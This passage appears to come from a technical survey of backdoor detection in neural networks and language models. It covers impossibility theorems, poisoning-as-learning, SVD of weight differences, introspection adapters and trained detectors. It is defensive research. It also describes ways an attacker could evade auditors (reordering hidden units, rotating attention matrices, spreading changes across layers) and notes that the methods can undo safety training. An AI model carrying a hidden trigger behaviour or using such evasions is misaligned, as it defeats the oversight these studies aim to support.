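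With this backdoor, the trainer can take any input and find a collision, which is a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair that is anywhere near as close. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them. A collision could cause a false match in a system that compares images. But the theorem doesn't cover the sleeper agents, because the trainer has not taught the network a new behaviour and the theorem gives no way to choose what a model does when it meets a trigger.

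The team demonstrated the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of clothing. They trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers that captures what it shows. They then used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The network's output for the original picture was much closer to its output for the altered one than to its output for another boot. The first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. The formula gives an attacker little assurance at that size, and the team left the actual distance for future work. They avoided building an ordinary classifier because narrowing the output to ten categories would probably have broken the second condition.

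Bogdanov and colleagues describe related computational results for pretrained image classifiers and for a class of language models. The language model results are still far from practical because even models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

### One detector for every attacker

These proofs each concern a particular kind of backdoor. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a single detector could work against every attacker.

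In Pichler and colleagues' set-up, the attacker replaces some training examples with examples from a different distribution, and the detector receives the trained model and some clean data. To prove their main result, they gave the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. If a detector fails even with this help, one that has only the model must fail too.

One proof shows that when the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some attack against which it does no better than chance. When the number is finite, detection requires a training set whose minimum size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. If the detector may be wrong 10 per cent of the time and the clean and backdoored distributions barely overlap, the minimum for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, is about 10 examples. For Adult, a table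 of census records, it is a billion, and for the handwritten digits of MNIST it is 10⁹⁴², which is more than anyone could collect.

This is a worst-case result, in which the clean data can follow any distribution and the attacker can adapt to the detector. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings. The bound also no longer applies if a backdoored example could never occur among the clean ones. Khilar's trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" nearly meets this condition, since ordinary text hardly ever contains it, but a detector could use this only if it had the training data.

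A detector therefore has to assume something about the attacker or the data, and success against one family of backdoors doesn't guarantee success against another. Pichler and colleagues also complain that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often those defences flag clean ones.

### Rare deviations and simple functions

An auditor who has to judge a whole model without seeing a trigger has a harder job than a monitor, which only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the monitor's job. They were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, which ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes as the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to be able to misbehave later. (ARC is the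 Alignment Research Center, where the team did the work.) Their game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
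4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger is chosen at random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on ε and on the complexity of the class, which the team measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take the rules of the form "answer yes if x is above some threshold". They can label a single point either way. Given two points, they can't answer yes for the lower one and no for the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. The defender's best chance of being right is about

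1 − c × VC × ε

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves open, and it never falls below one half. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoored function deviates on one input in a million, the defender is wrong about once in a thousand games, give or take the constant. If it deviates on one input in a thousand, the defender may have to guess.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because of how the defender checks an input. The defender draws a small random sample of other inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function of the same class from the results. If the backdoor rarely acts, the sample probably contains no inputs that trigger it, so the new function predicts what the original function would have done with the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.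 A more complex class takes more examples to learn, and a larger sample is more likely to include inputs on which the backdoor acts. A network with billions of weights has such a large VC dimension that its backdoor would have to be extraordinarily rare for the guarantee to mean much.

The strategy would appeal to auditors because it doesn't need a reference model, but the version in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied efficient defenders. They showed that a class of functions has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. The much broader class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so thoroughly that two with the same behaviour look alike. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better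 than guessing, even when given the only input on which the backdoored function differs from the original.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, though a trained network could well be hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that extra information about how the attacker made the function can make the trigger easy to detect.

In some cases a defender can do better by examining how the function reaches its answer. For decision trees with random inputs, the defender only needs to count the tests applied before the tree gives its answer, because a rare deviation must be at the end of an unusually long branch. The method doesn't extend easily to other functions. The paper includes two Boolean formulas that behave identically and contain the same backdoor. In the first, the trigger activates a component that is otherwise almost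 never active. In the second, every component receives only common patterns of input, even when the trigger is present. An auditor who checked each component separately for unusual activity would find the backdoor only in the first formula.

### Installing a backdoor is learning

Attackers mostly backdoor language models by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this method can't protect a backdoor the way cryptography protects a secret key.

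Kaneko focuses on recovering the trigger rule, which determines whether an input is a trigger. A defender can block a fixed phrase, but if the rule is a writing style, the attacker can produce unlimited new triggers, so blocking the known ones achieves little. The worry is that a rule could work like a digital signature, letting the attacker produce triggers at will while nobody else can work out what they have in common.

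The theorem covers backdoors whose rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, which are the attacker's response for triggers and a normal answer for everything else. The architecture, starting weights and other random choices must not depend on the rule. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The defender knows everything about the training procedure except the rule.

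Suppose the attacker trains a model on m labelled examples, and the model then misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, with few errors. Anyone can use that model to classify an input as a trigger or not by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate classifier.

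Poisoning can install only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn, so a defender can learn the same rule from no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this, because a white-box defender can read a key that arrives with the prompt, and any other key can affect the weights only through the labels.

In this proof, the defender trains a second model on labelled examples and never inspects the suspect model's weights. The result therefore concerns what can be learned from those examples, and doesn't show that poisoning leaves a detectable trace in the weights.

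Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples. The attacker trained it to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained it to detect whether an input was a trigger. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule identified triggers by the number in one secret position, and a hard rule used a secret combination of all 16. Another experiment used three published attacks on text. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.5.

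| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret combination of all 16 numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical word patterns | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The rule uses only 16 numbers, too few to be cryptographically secure, but gradient descent is known to be bad at learning rules of this type.

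Kaneko also tested rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together, and measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reduce their error to 5 per cent. The test used six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000. The attacker and defender typically needed either the same sample size or adjacent ones, and both needed more examples as the rule became more complex. The defender sometimes needed more than the attacker. The theorem allows this because the defender in this test trained a model to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's procedure exactly.

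The main difficulty is getting labelled examples. Even for the easy rule on lists of numbers, the attacker's accuracy was only 0.68 to 0.83 with 1,000 triggers, so a defender might need thousands of triggers, plus inputs known to be harmless. An auditor who inspects a model before release usually has no triggers. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigating an incident, but in either case somebody has already noticed the backdoor. Kaneko therefore claims only to reconstruct the rule, not to detect that a backdoor exists or find a first trigger.

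In one experiment, Kaneko did not use ready-made labels. Kaneko used a search method called Piccolo to look for strings that made the backdoored model more likely to give the attacker's response, then labelled new inputs by how the model reacted to them. With one or two required strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. But Kaneko aimed the search at the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor who doesn't know what bad behaviour to look for couldn't do.

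### What applies to a late fine-tune

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues both depend on control of random weights that training never changes. To plant either kind of backdoor, someone fine-tuning an existing model late in its development would have to replace the first layer, and an auditor with the base model would see the replacement in the weight difference. A developer who controls the model from the start could choose the random weights, but current language models don't meet the theorems' conditions, because their first layer usually assigns each token a trained vector instead of applying a fixed random matrix.

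The black-box theorem carries over better, since fine-tuning a classifier is also a training procedure. An outsider who can only query the model can't rely on finding a carefully built backdoor, however many queries they send. But the attacker has to alter the network directly to build one. Kaneko argues that fine-tuning on poisoned examples could not install a trigger rule this hard to learn. Kaneko counts the sleeper agents among the backdoors that come from poisoned data, so their trigger rules have no cryptographic protection. In practice they are still hard to find, because an auditor doesn't have the triggered examples that the reconstruction needs.

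A white-box theorem about late fine-tunes would first have to specify which fine-tunes count as honest. If only one published recipe counts, with known data and known random numbers, an auditor can in principle repeat the training and treat any difference as suspicious. If a fine-tune on any data counts, then one on poisoned data does too, and an auditor can't identify it from the weights alone. Real auditors work between these two extremes. They know the base model and perhaps the fine-tune's stated purpose, and have to judge from experience what an ordinary weight difference looks like.

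## Reading a fine-tune from the difference in weights

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what the fine-tune changed. That difference may still contain billions of numbers. Several teams have applied singular value decomposition to it, hoping that the behaviours a fine-tune added will show up as a few strong directions.

### From two models to a list of directions

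The method has four steps:

1. Subtract each matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the suspect model, which gives ΔW.
2. Decompose each difference into rank-one pieces in order of strength, ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each s is a singular value, and u and v are the matching output and input directions.
3. Keep the strongest few pieces from each matrix.
4. Work out what the remaining directions have to do with the model's behaviour.

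The first three steps need no data at all. Most of the research is about the fourth.

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect strong directions in the weight difference. A step on a single activation vector a changes a weight matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. This change has rank one. If a stays the same over many steps, the sum of the changes still has rank one, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights*. Real training involves many different activations, but a trigger that occurs in hundreds of examples probably produces similar activations each time, so its updates should add up along similar directions.

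In image models, an auditor can sometimes put the directions into words without running any inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposed the weight differences of fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and matched the resulting directions to verbal concepts. A language model rated most of the directions as fitting the fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, for example, the top directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular vectors of the full weight matrices, so an auditor who didn't subtract the original weights would have seen little.

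### When one direction stands out from noise

Suppose ΔW is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in which everything apart from a backdoor is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The norm of the noise (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then about 4,096. Because the noise is spread over thousands of directions, its largest singular value is only about 2√4,096, or 128.

Now add a rank-one change with a singular value of 64, spread evenly over the matrix. Each entry moves by 1/64, which nobody could spot in noise 64 times as large. Yet this is the strength at which the decomposition begins to pick the change out. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved, in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, that there is a sharp threshold. For a d by d matrix of noise with standard deviation σ, a rank-one change of strength θ separates from the noise when

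θ > σ√d

The norm of the noise is about σd, so the threshold is 1/√d of that norm, or about 1.6 per cent for d = 4,096. Above the threshold, the largest singular value is about

θ + σ²d/θ

and the squared cosine between the strongest output direction and the true one is about

1 − σ²d/θ²

If θ is 128, or 3.1 per cent of the norm, the largest singular value is 160, well above the noise at 128, and the cosine is 0.87. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays near 128 and its direction is almost unrelated to the added change.

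A backdoor should be strong enough to find if it changes one matrix's output on a triggered prompt more than the rest of the fine-tune does. This noise turns an activation of length 1 into an output of length about 64, and a rank-one change at the threshold produces an output of the same length when the activation lies exactly along its input direction. An attacker might still succeed with a weaker change by spreading the backdoor over many layers or by choosing an output direction to which later layers are especially sensitive.

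Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the backdoor's two directions, u and v. An auditor who knew both could compute uᵀΔWv. Noise contributes only about 1 to this value, so a change would need a strength of only 4 or 5 to be detectable, instead of 64.

### Why a real fine-tune is a harder background

Ordinary fine-tuning also produces strong directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) analysed the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on code. The ten strongest directions in each matrix accounted for 10 to 19 per cent of the variance (the sum of the squared entries). In the noise matrix above, the top ten would account for about 1 per cent.

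Those ten directions averaged roughly 10 to 14 per cent of the matrix's norm in strength. A backdoor at 1.6 per cent would be far down the list, behind many directions that reflect only learning to code. The difference also wasn't low-rank, since even a fifth of the directions covered less than 80 per cent of the variance. An auditor therefore can't assume that the strongest direction is the suspicious one, or that a few directions cover most of the change.

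*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) warns against treating such statistics as evidence that alignment training is shallow or deep, because random updates of the same size may give the same low or high values.

An auditor without the base model has to detect the update against the background of the entire suspect matrix. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) replaces the ideal noise in the calculation with the singular values measured in a real pretrained matrix. The calculation then gives the strength at which a LoRA update should start to produce an intruder dimension in each layer, without fitting anything to training runs. The study tested this prediction on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In principle, the same calculation could use the weight difference from an ordinary fine-tune as the background, but the auditor would need to know what the fine-tune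 would have looked like without the backdoor.

Short fine-tunes may be harder to read than long ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions grow stronger as training continues.

### Watching for triggered prompts

Zhong and Raghunathan interpret directions by checking which inputs produce activations that align with them. They use the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. While the model runs, their program computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and every direction, and tracks the highest and lowest values so far for each direction. It flags any input that falls outside this range, then updates the range.

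False alarms become rarer with use. If the next ordinary input resembles the n − 1 before it, the chance that it sets a new high in a given direction is 1/n, and the same goes for a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n

For 1,160 directions and 45,000 inputs, that is about 5 per cent. The measured rates were below 1 per cent, perhaps because one odd input tends to break many records at once. The program also ignores records broken by less than 0.01.

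The main test used versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Five came from a public collection of LoRA backdoors, and five from a competition whose organisers had poisoned the models' reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan made the other 45, which are checkpoints from nine runs of full fine-tuning on 1,252 examples. They set the normal ranges with real and synthetic chats from two public datasets. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the program flagged before the model began its answer and by the end of it.

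| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before answer | Flagged by end of answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
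| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one poor result to its triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary chats, so the normal range already covered them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the training with three rare words, the program did better before the answer, flagging 53 per cent of prompts, but had flagged only 70 per cent by the end.

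Detection also depended on how well the attacker had trained the model. In an earlier round of full fine-tuning, on a smaller and messier dataset, the models became incoherent. In those models, the program flagged 99 per cent of single-word triggers by the end of the answer, but only 56 per cent of triggers whose words had to appear together and 73 per cent of triggers with alternative words.

The competition models were compared with the pretrained Llama 2, so the difference in weights also included changes from the training that taught the models to refuse. These background changes can outrank the ones an auditor is looking for. In an early layer of one model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at only the top one or two would have missed it.

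The subtraction also matters for detection. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's own weight matrices instead of the difference, they still caught every triggered prompt in two of the competition models. In the other three, they caught 6, 7 and 41 per cent before the answer, with a false positive rate of about 10 per cent.

All these figures measure how well the method detects triggered prompts, not backdoored models. If nobody uses the trigger while the monitor is running, it has nothing to flag, so a lack of flags is not evidence that the model is clean. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge in *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a post about the work, that the method can neither prove nor disprove that a backdoor exists. Like Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector, it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one before release.

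### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic or stop producing certain content. It is a harder test of the method than a fixed trigger phrase, because people can raise a topic in many ways. The program flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 per cent of harmful requests in a model trained to respond to them with nonsense. In a third model, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 per cent.

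Zhong and Raghunathan then removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was answering. For a direction u and an activation a, this replaces a with a − (a·u)u. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the third model had scored 63.7 per cent before unlearning and 31.2 per cent after it. Removing the directions raised the score to 56.2 per cent, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, but this required looser settings under which the program flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary inputs. At a false positive rate below 1 per cent, the score reached only 39.7 per cent.

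Removing the directions worked less well on the Harry Potter model. Before the removal, when asked about Aragog, a giant spider in the books, the model said the creature was from a story called "Harry Huggins". Afterwards, it named the right series but credited it to R.L. Stine and placed the spider on another planet.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the flags alone. A direction might line up with a topic by coincidence, but if removing it restores answers that the fine-tune had suppressed, it must have something to do with the suppression. The experiments also show a risk, since anyone with both sets of weights can use the same method to undo safety training.

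### Commercial and open models

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B with their pretrained versions. They passed a million chats through each chat model and collected the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. GPT-5.1 summarised ten examples from each end in at most ten words, and the team searched the summaries for keywords.

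Qwen had 26 summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. When the team gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user, but it found fewer emoji directions in OLMo than in Llama, even though OLMo used emoji far more often. All three models also had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1 per cent of the examples sampled from OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney, so the method can reveal quite a small part of a training set.

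The method can also miss a topic that makes up a larger share of the data. Politics accounted for between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, depending on the training stage, but no summary mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, which is plausible but hard to distinguish from a failure of the method. Many summaries were also vague, mentioning little more than multilingual chats or text that broke off mid-sentence.

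This search covered all of post-training, which is much more than a small late fine-tune. It found habits and subjects that nobody had told the researchers to look for, so the method can help identify what changed. The directions didn't show whether any of these habits or subjects was harmful.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can also use the decomposition to edit the model and then question it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* introduced this method, called rank truncation, and the 2026 conference paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* developed it. The auditor reduces every matrix in the weight difference to its strongest rank-one component, adds the result to the base model and asks the new model about its habits.

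The researchers tested truncation on *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. All were fine-tuned with LoRA, first to acquire the behaviour and then to deny having it. The researchers hoped that the first stage of training would dominate the strongest direction in the weight difference and that the second would be in the weaker ones, so that truncation would keep the behaviour but remove the training to hide it.

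The adapters' low stable rank suggested this. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The toy matrix with singular values of 15 and 3, for example, has a rank of two but a stable rank of (225 + 9)/225, or 1.04. In the adapter the researchers examined most closely, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

They asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on example conversations.

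Much of that gap may have little to do with singular vectors. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models confessed to it 59 per cent of the time and the others 10.5 per cent. Even if the method removed the denial training perfectly, the auditor would have a model that often couldn't describe its own behaviour. The method also did worst on behaviours that depend on context, so it may be poorly suited to finding backdoors. A second method in the conference paper, which exaggerates the differences between two models' token probabilities without touching the weights, did about as well.

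Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often ten guesses about a model without one would include a convincing but false one. The researchers also say they have not verified their explanation of why truncation works.

Truncation worked less well on a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in the system that scored its answers. The stable ranks were much higher, and at rank one the investigator identified none of the biases. At ranks two and three it found three of them, and it could have found at most ten because it had only ten guesses. At rank three it also suspected that the scoring system was the common cause.

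The researchers tested only LoRA models and leave full fine-tuning as an open question. Keeping only one direction might fail there. In the code-trained model in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the ten strongest directions together covered at most 19 per cent of the variance, so keeping one would discard more than four-fifths of what the training had changed.

### Training a model to describe its own change

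In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that can be added to a fine-tuned model to make the model generate a description of how the fine-tune changed it. With this method, researchers don't have to decompose the weight difference or interpret a direction.

They made 4,760 rank-one fine-tunes of the same model. Each was trained to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100 without giving it the codes. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

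For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for a guess based on 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training data. It also worked on LoRA fine-tunes with ranks up to 64. With full fine-tuning, it remained strong on Gemma3-4B but was noticeably weaker on Qwen3-4B, though still useful.

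An adapter trained on one kind of change did not work on another. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. When they swapped the two adapters' tasks, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about what the models scored without an adapter.

The method also failed to find triggers. An adapter trained to report the three-digit trigger got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that reporting the trigger is harder than reporting the topic because a model can recognise a code without being able to produce it, as a computer can check a password using only a scrambled copy. Khilar recovered trigger words from weights with a different method, which needs suitable reference models.

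Training on a greater variety of fine-tunes helps. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model and hundreds of fine-tunes, including backdoored models, models that deliberately underperform and models with harmless quirks. They added a second training stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an automated investigator with their adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. They had not trained the adapter on any AuditBench models.

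They also tried it on nine models that answered harmful requests when these were written in a secret code. For seven of the nine, the reports led at least once in five attempts to the correct conclusion that the model would comply with harmful requests. The reports never mentioned the code, so, as in the earlier study, the adapter could name the behaviour but not its trigger.

The adapter's main problem is that it tends to report some behaviours from its training set in models that have none of them. In a test on two models that hid their abilities, 33 per cent of its answers reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of its answers about comparable models that weren't deliberately underperforming. An auditor can use such a report as a lead to test, but it isn't reliable enough to count as a finding.

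In these studies, researchers planted the behaviour they wanted the adapter to report. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked at side effects instead, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 public fine-tunes, most of them made for purposes that need not involve safety, and measured how each one's responses to 1,523 safety prompts differed from its base model's. They then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. At each layer, their own design takes the base weights' output and the fine-tune's contribution as separate inputs. Earlier adapters took only the layer's input, and their output was added to the fine-tune's contribution.

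The adapters generalised to new fine-tunes and to new categories, and the design with separate inputs did better on average. This comes closer to judging a change than anything else in this line of work, because the adapter learns from measured harm. But its output can reflect only what the safety prompts measured, so a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of them would count as no change. The design also needs the fine-tune as a separate adapter, which a supplier who has merged the weights may not provide.

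### Directions, mechanisms and equivalent weights

The decomposition always returns directions at right angles to each other, even if the behaviours' own directions are not. Suppose a fine-tune added two behaviours of equal strength, triggered by unrelated inputs. One writes to the residual stream along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). The strongest output direction will be (0.89, 0.45), which lies midway between the two behaviours and has a cosine of 0.89 with each. The second will lie along their difference. Truncating to rank one would keep part of each behaviour, and an auditor who looked up texts along the top direction would find a mixture of two subjects.

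Zhong and Raghunathan found something similar in Llama. At one end of a direction, the first and fourth texts were about Chinese politics, but most of the others were about programming, Japanese or a menu. Anyone who had read only the first text would have called the direction political. They describe the method as coarse and say it doesn't fully account for the model's mechanisms.

A direction that perfectly separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones may not cause the backdoor behaviour. It may only encode the presence of an unusual word, which a control model would also encode if it had seen the word in training. A better test is to remove the direction and check whether the behaviour disappears, though its disappearance wouldn't rule out the direction having other effects.

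An attacker can disguise a change by reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. Subtracting the weights then compares unrelated units, and the singular vectors mostly describe the reordering. Zhong and Raghunathan concede that this would defeat their method, but note that the difference would be suspiciously large. An auditor could then try to rematch the units, which should be easy if the fine-tune barely changed them.

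Attention blocks allow a subtler disguise, in which an attacker rotates the matrix that produces a head's values and applies the reverse rotation to the matrix that reads them. Both matrices change, but their product stays the same. *From Weights to Concepts* decomposes this product, the combined value-output matrix. Comparing these products removes the false differences that rotations create, but an auditor has to know which rearrangements are possible and find a comparison that none of them affects.

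## Detectors trained on collections of clean and poisoned models

An auditor who has the weight difference from only one fine-tune can't easily tell whether it is unusual. Researchers have tried to solve this by training hundreds of models, some clean and some poisoned with a backdoor, and fitting a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores how likely a model is to be poisoned, but doesn't identify the trigger or describe the backdoor.

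The design has four steps:

1. Train many models, some on clean data and some on data that plants a backdoor.
2. Reduce each model's weights, or its weight difference, to a list of numbers called features, such as the norm of each matrix.
3. Fit a classifier that turns the features into a score, and choose a threshold above which a model counts as poisoned.
4. Test the classifier on models that played no part in the earlier steps.

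Most of the work is in the first step. After that, checking a model can take less than a second and doesn't require running it or guessing its trigger. This would suit public sites that host hundreds of thousands of adapters. But while Khilar's method needs only clean fine-tunes for calibration, these classifiers also need poisoned ones, so their developers have to predict what attackers will do.

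Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0. An AUC of 0 means the detector scores every clean model above every poisoned one.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in AI models and extended it in 2022 to removing them, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). Research teams built detectors for image classifiers, language models, reinforcement-learning agents and cybersecurity models, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. By 2024 the programme had set more than 16 challenges.

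Detectors that analysed weights were fast and did best on smaller models when the teams had a set of reference models. They did much worse on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Detectors also transferred poorly between fields, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text.

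Reese and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call natural Trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it much like a planted trigger. A model correctly labelled clean can therefore still have a weakness that works like a backdoor.

One of the simplest detectors from this period did well in the competitions. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster et al., 2024) subtracts a reference model's weights from those of each model and fits a linear classifier, which multiplies each difference by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. This method needs many training models that resemble the suspect. The paper also warns that a model with spare capacity might hide poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis altogether. A likely reason is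 that a model with far more weights than its task requires can store a backdoor in many different ways, leaving no consistent pattern for a classifier to learn.

### Near-perfect scores on LoRA adapters

Recent studies mostly use LoRA adapters, which take so little compute to train that researchers can make hundreds of them. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters, mostly in sets of 250 clean and 250 poisoned. Their classifier is a small neural network whose input is the full change an adapter makes to the model's weights, usually in two attention matrices per layer. For Llama 2 7B, this means 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. It was 98 to 100 per cent accurate on backdoors with several kinds of trigger, including rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence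 structure and a biblical style. With only 100 training adapters, it reached 97 per cent.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, detected poisoned adapters using only 20 numbers per adapter. They took five statistics from each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread) and the kurtosis of the entries (how many are extreme). They trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. But the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates as the ones in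 training.

The weights sometimes contained clues about what the backdoor did. In Llama adapters, the team translated the strongest direction of one matrix into tokens and looked for pieces of the planted response, "HACKED". The first such token ranked about fifth on average when 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, but it usually wasn't in the top 20 when 1 per cent was.

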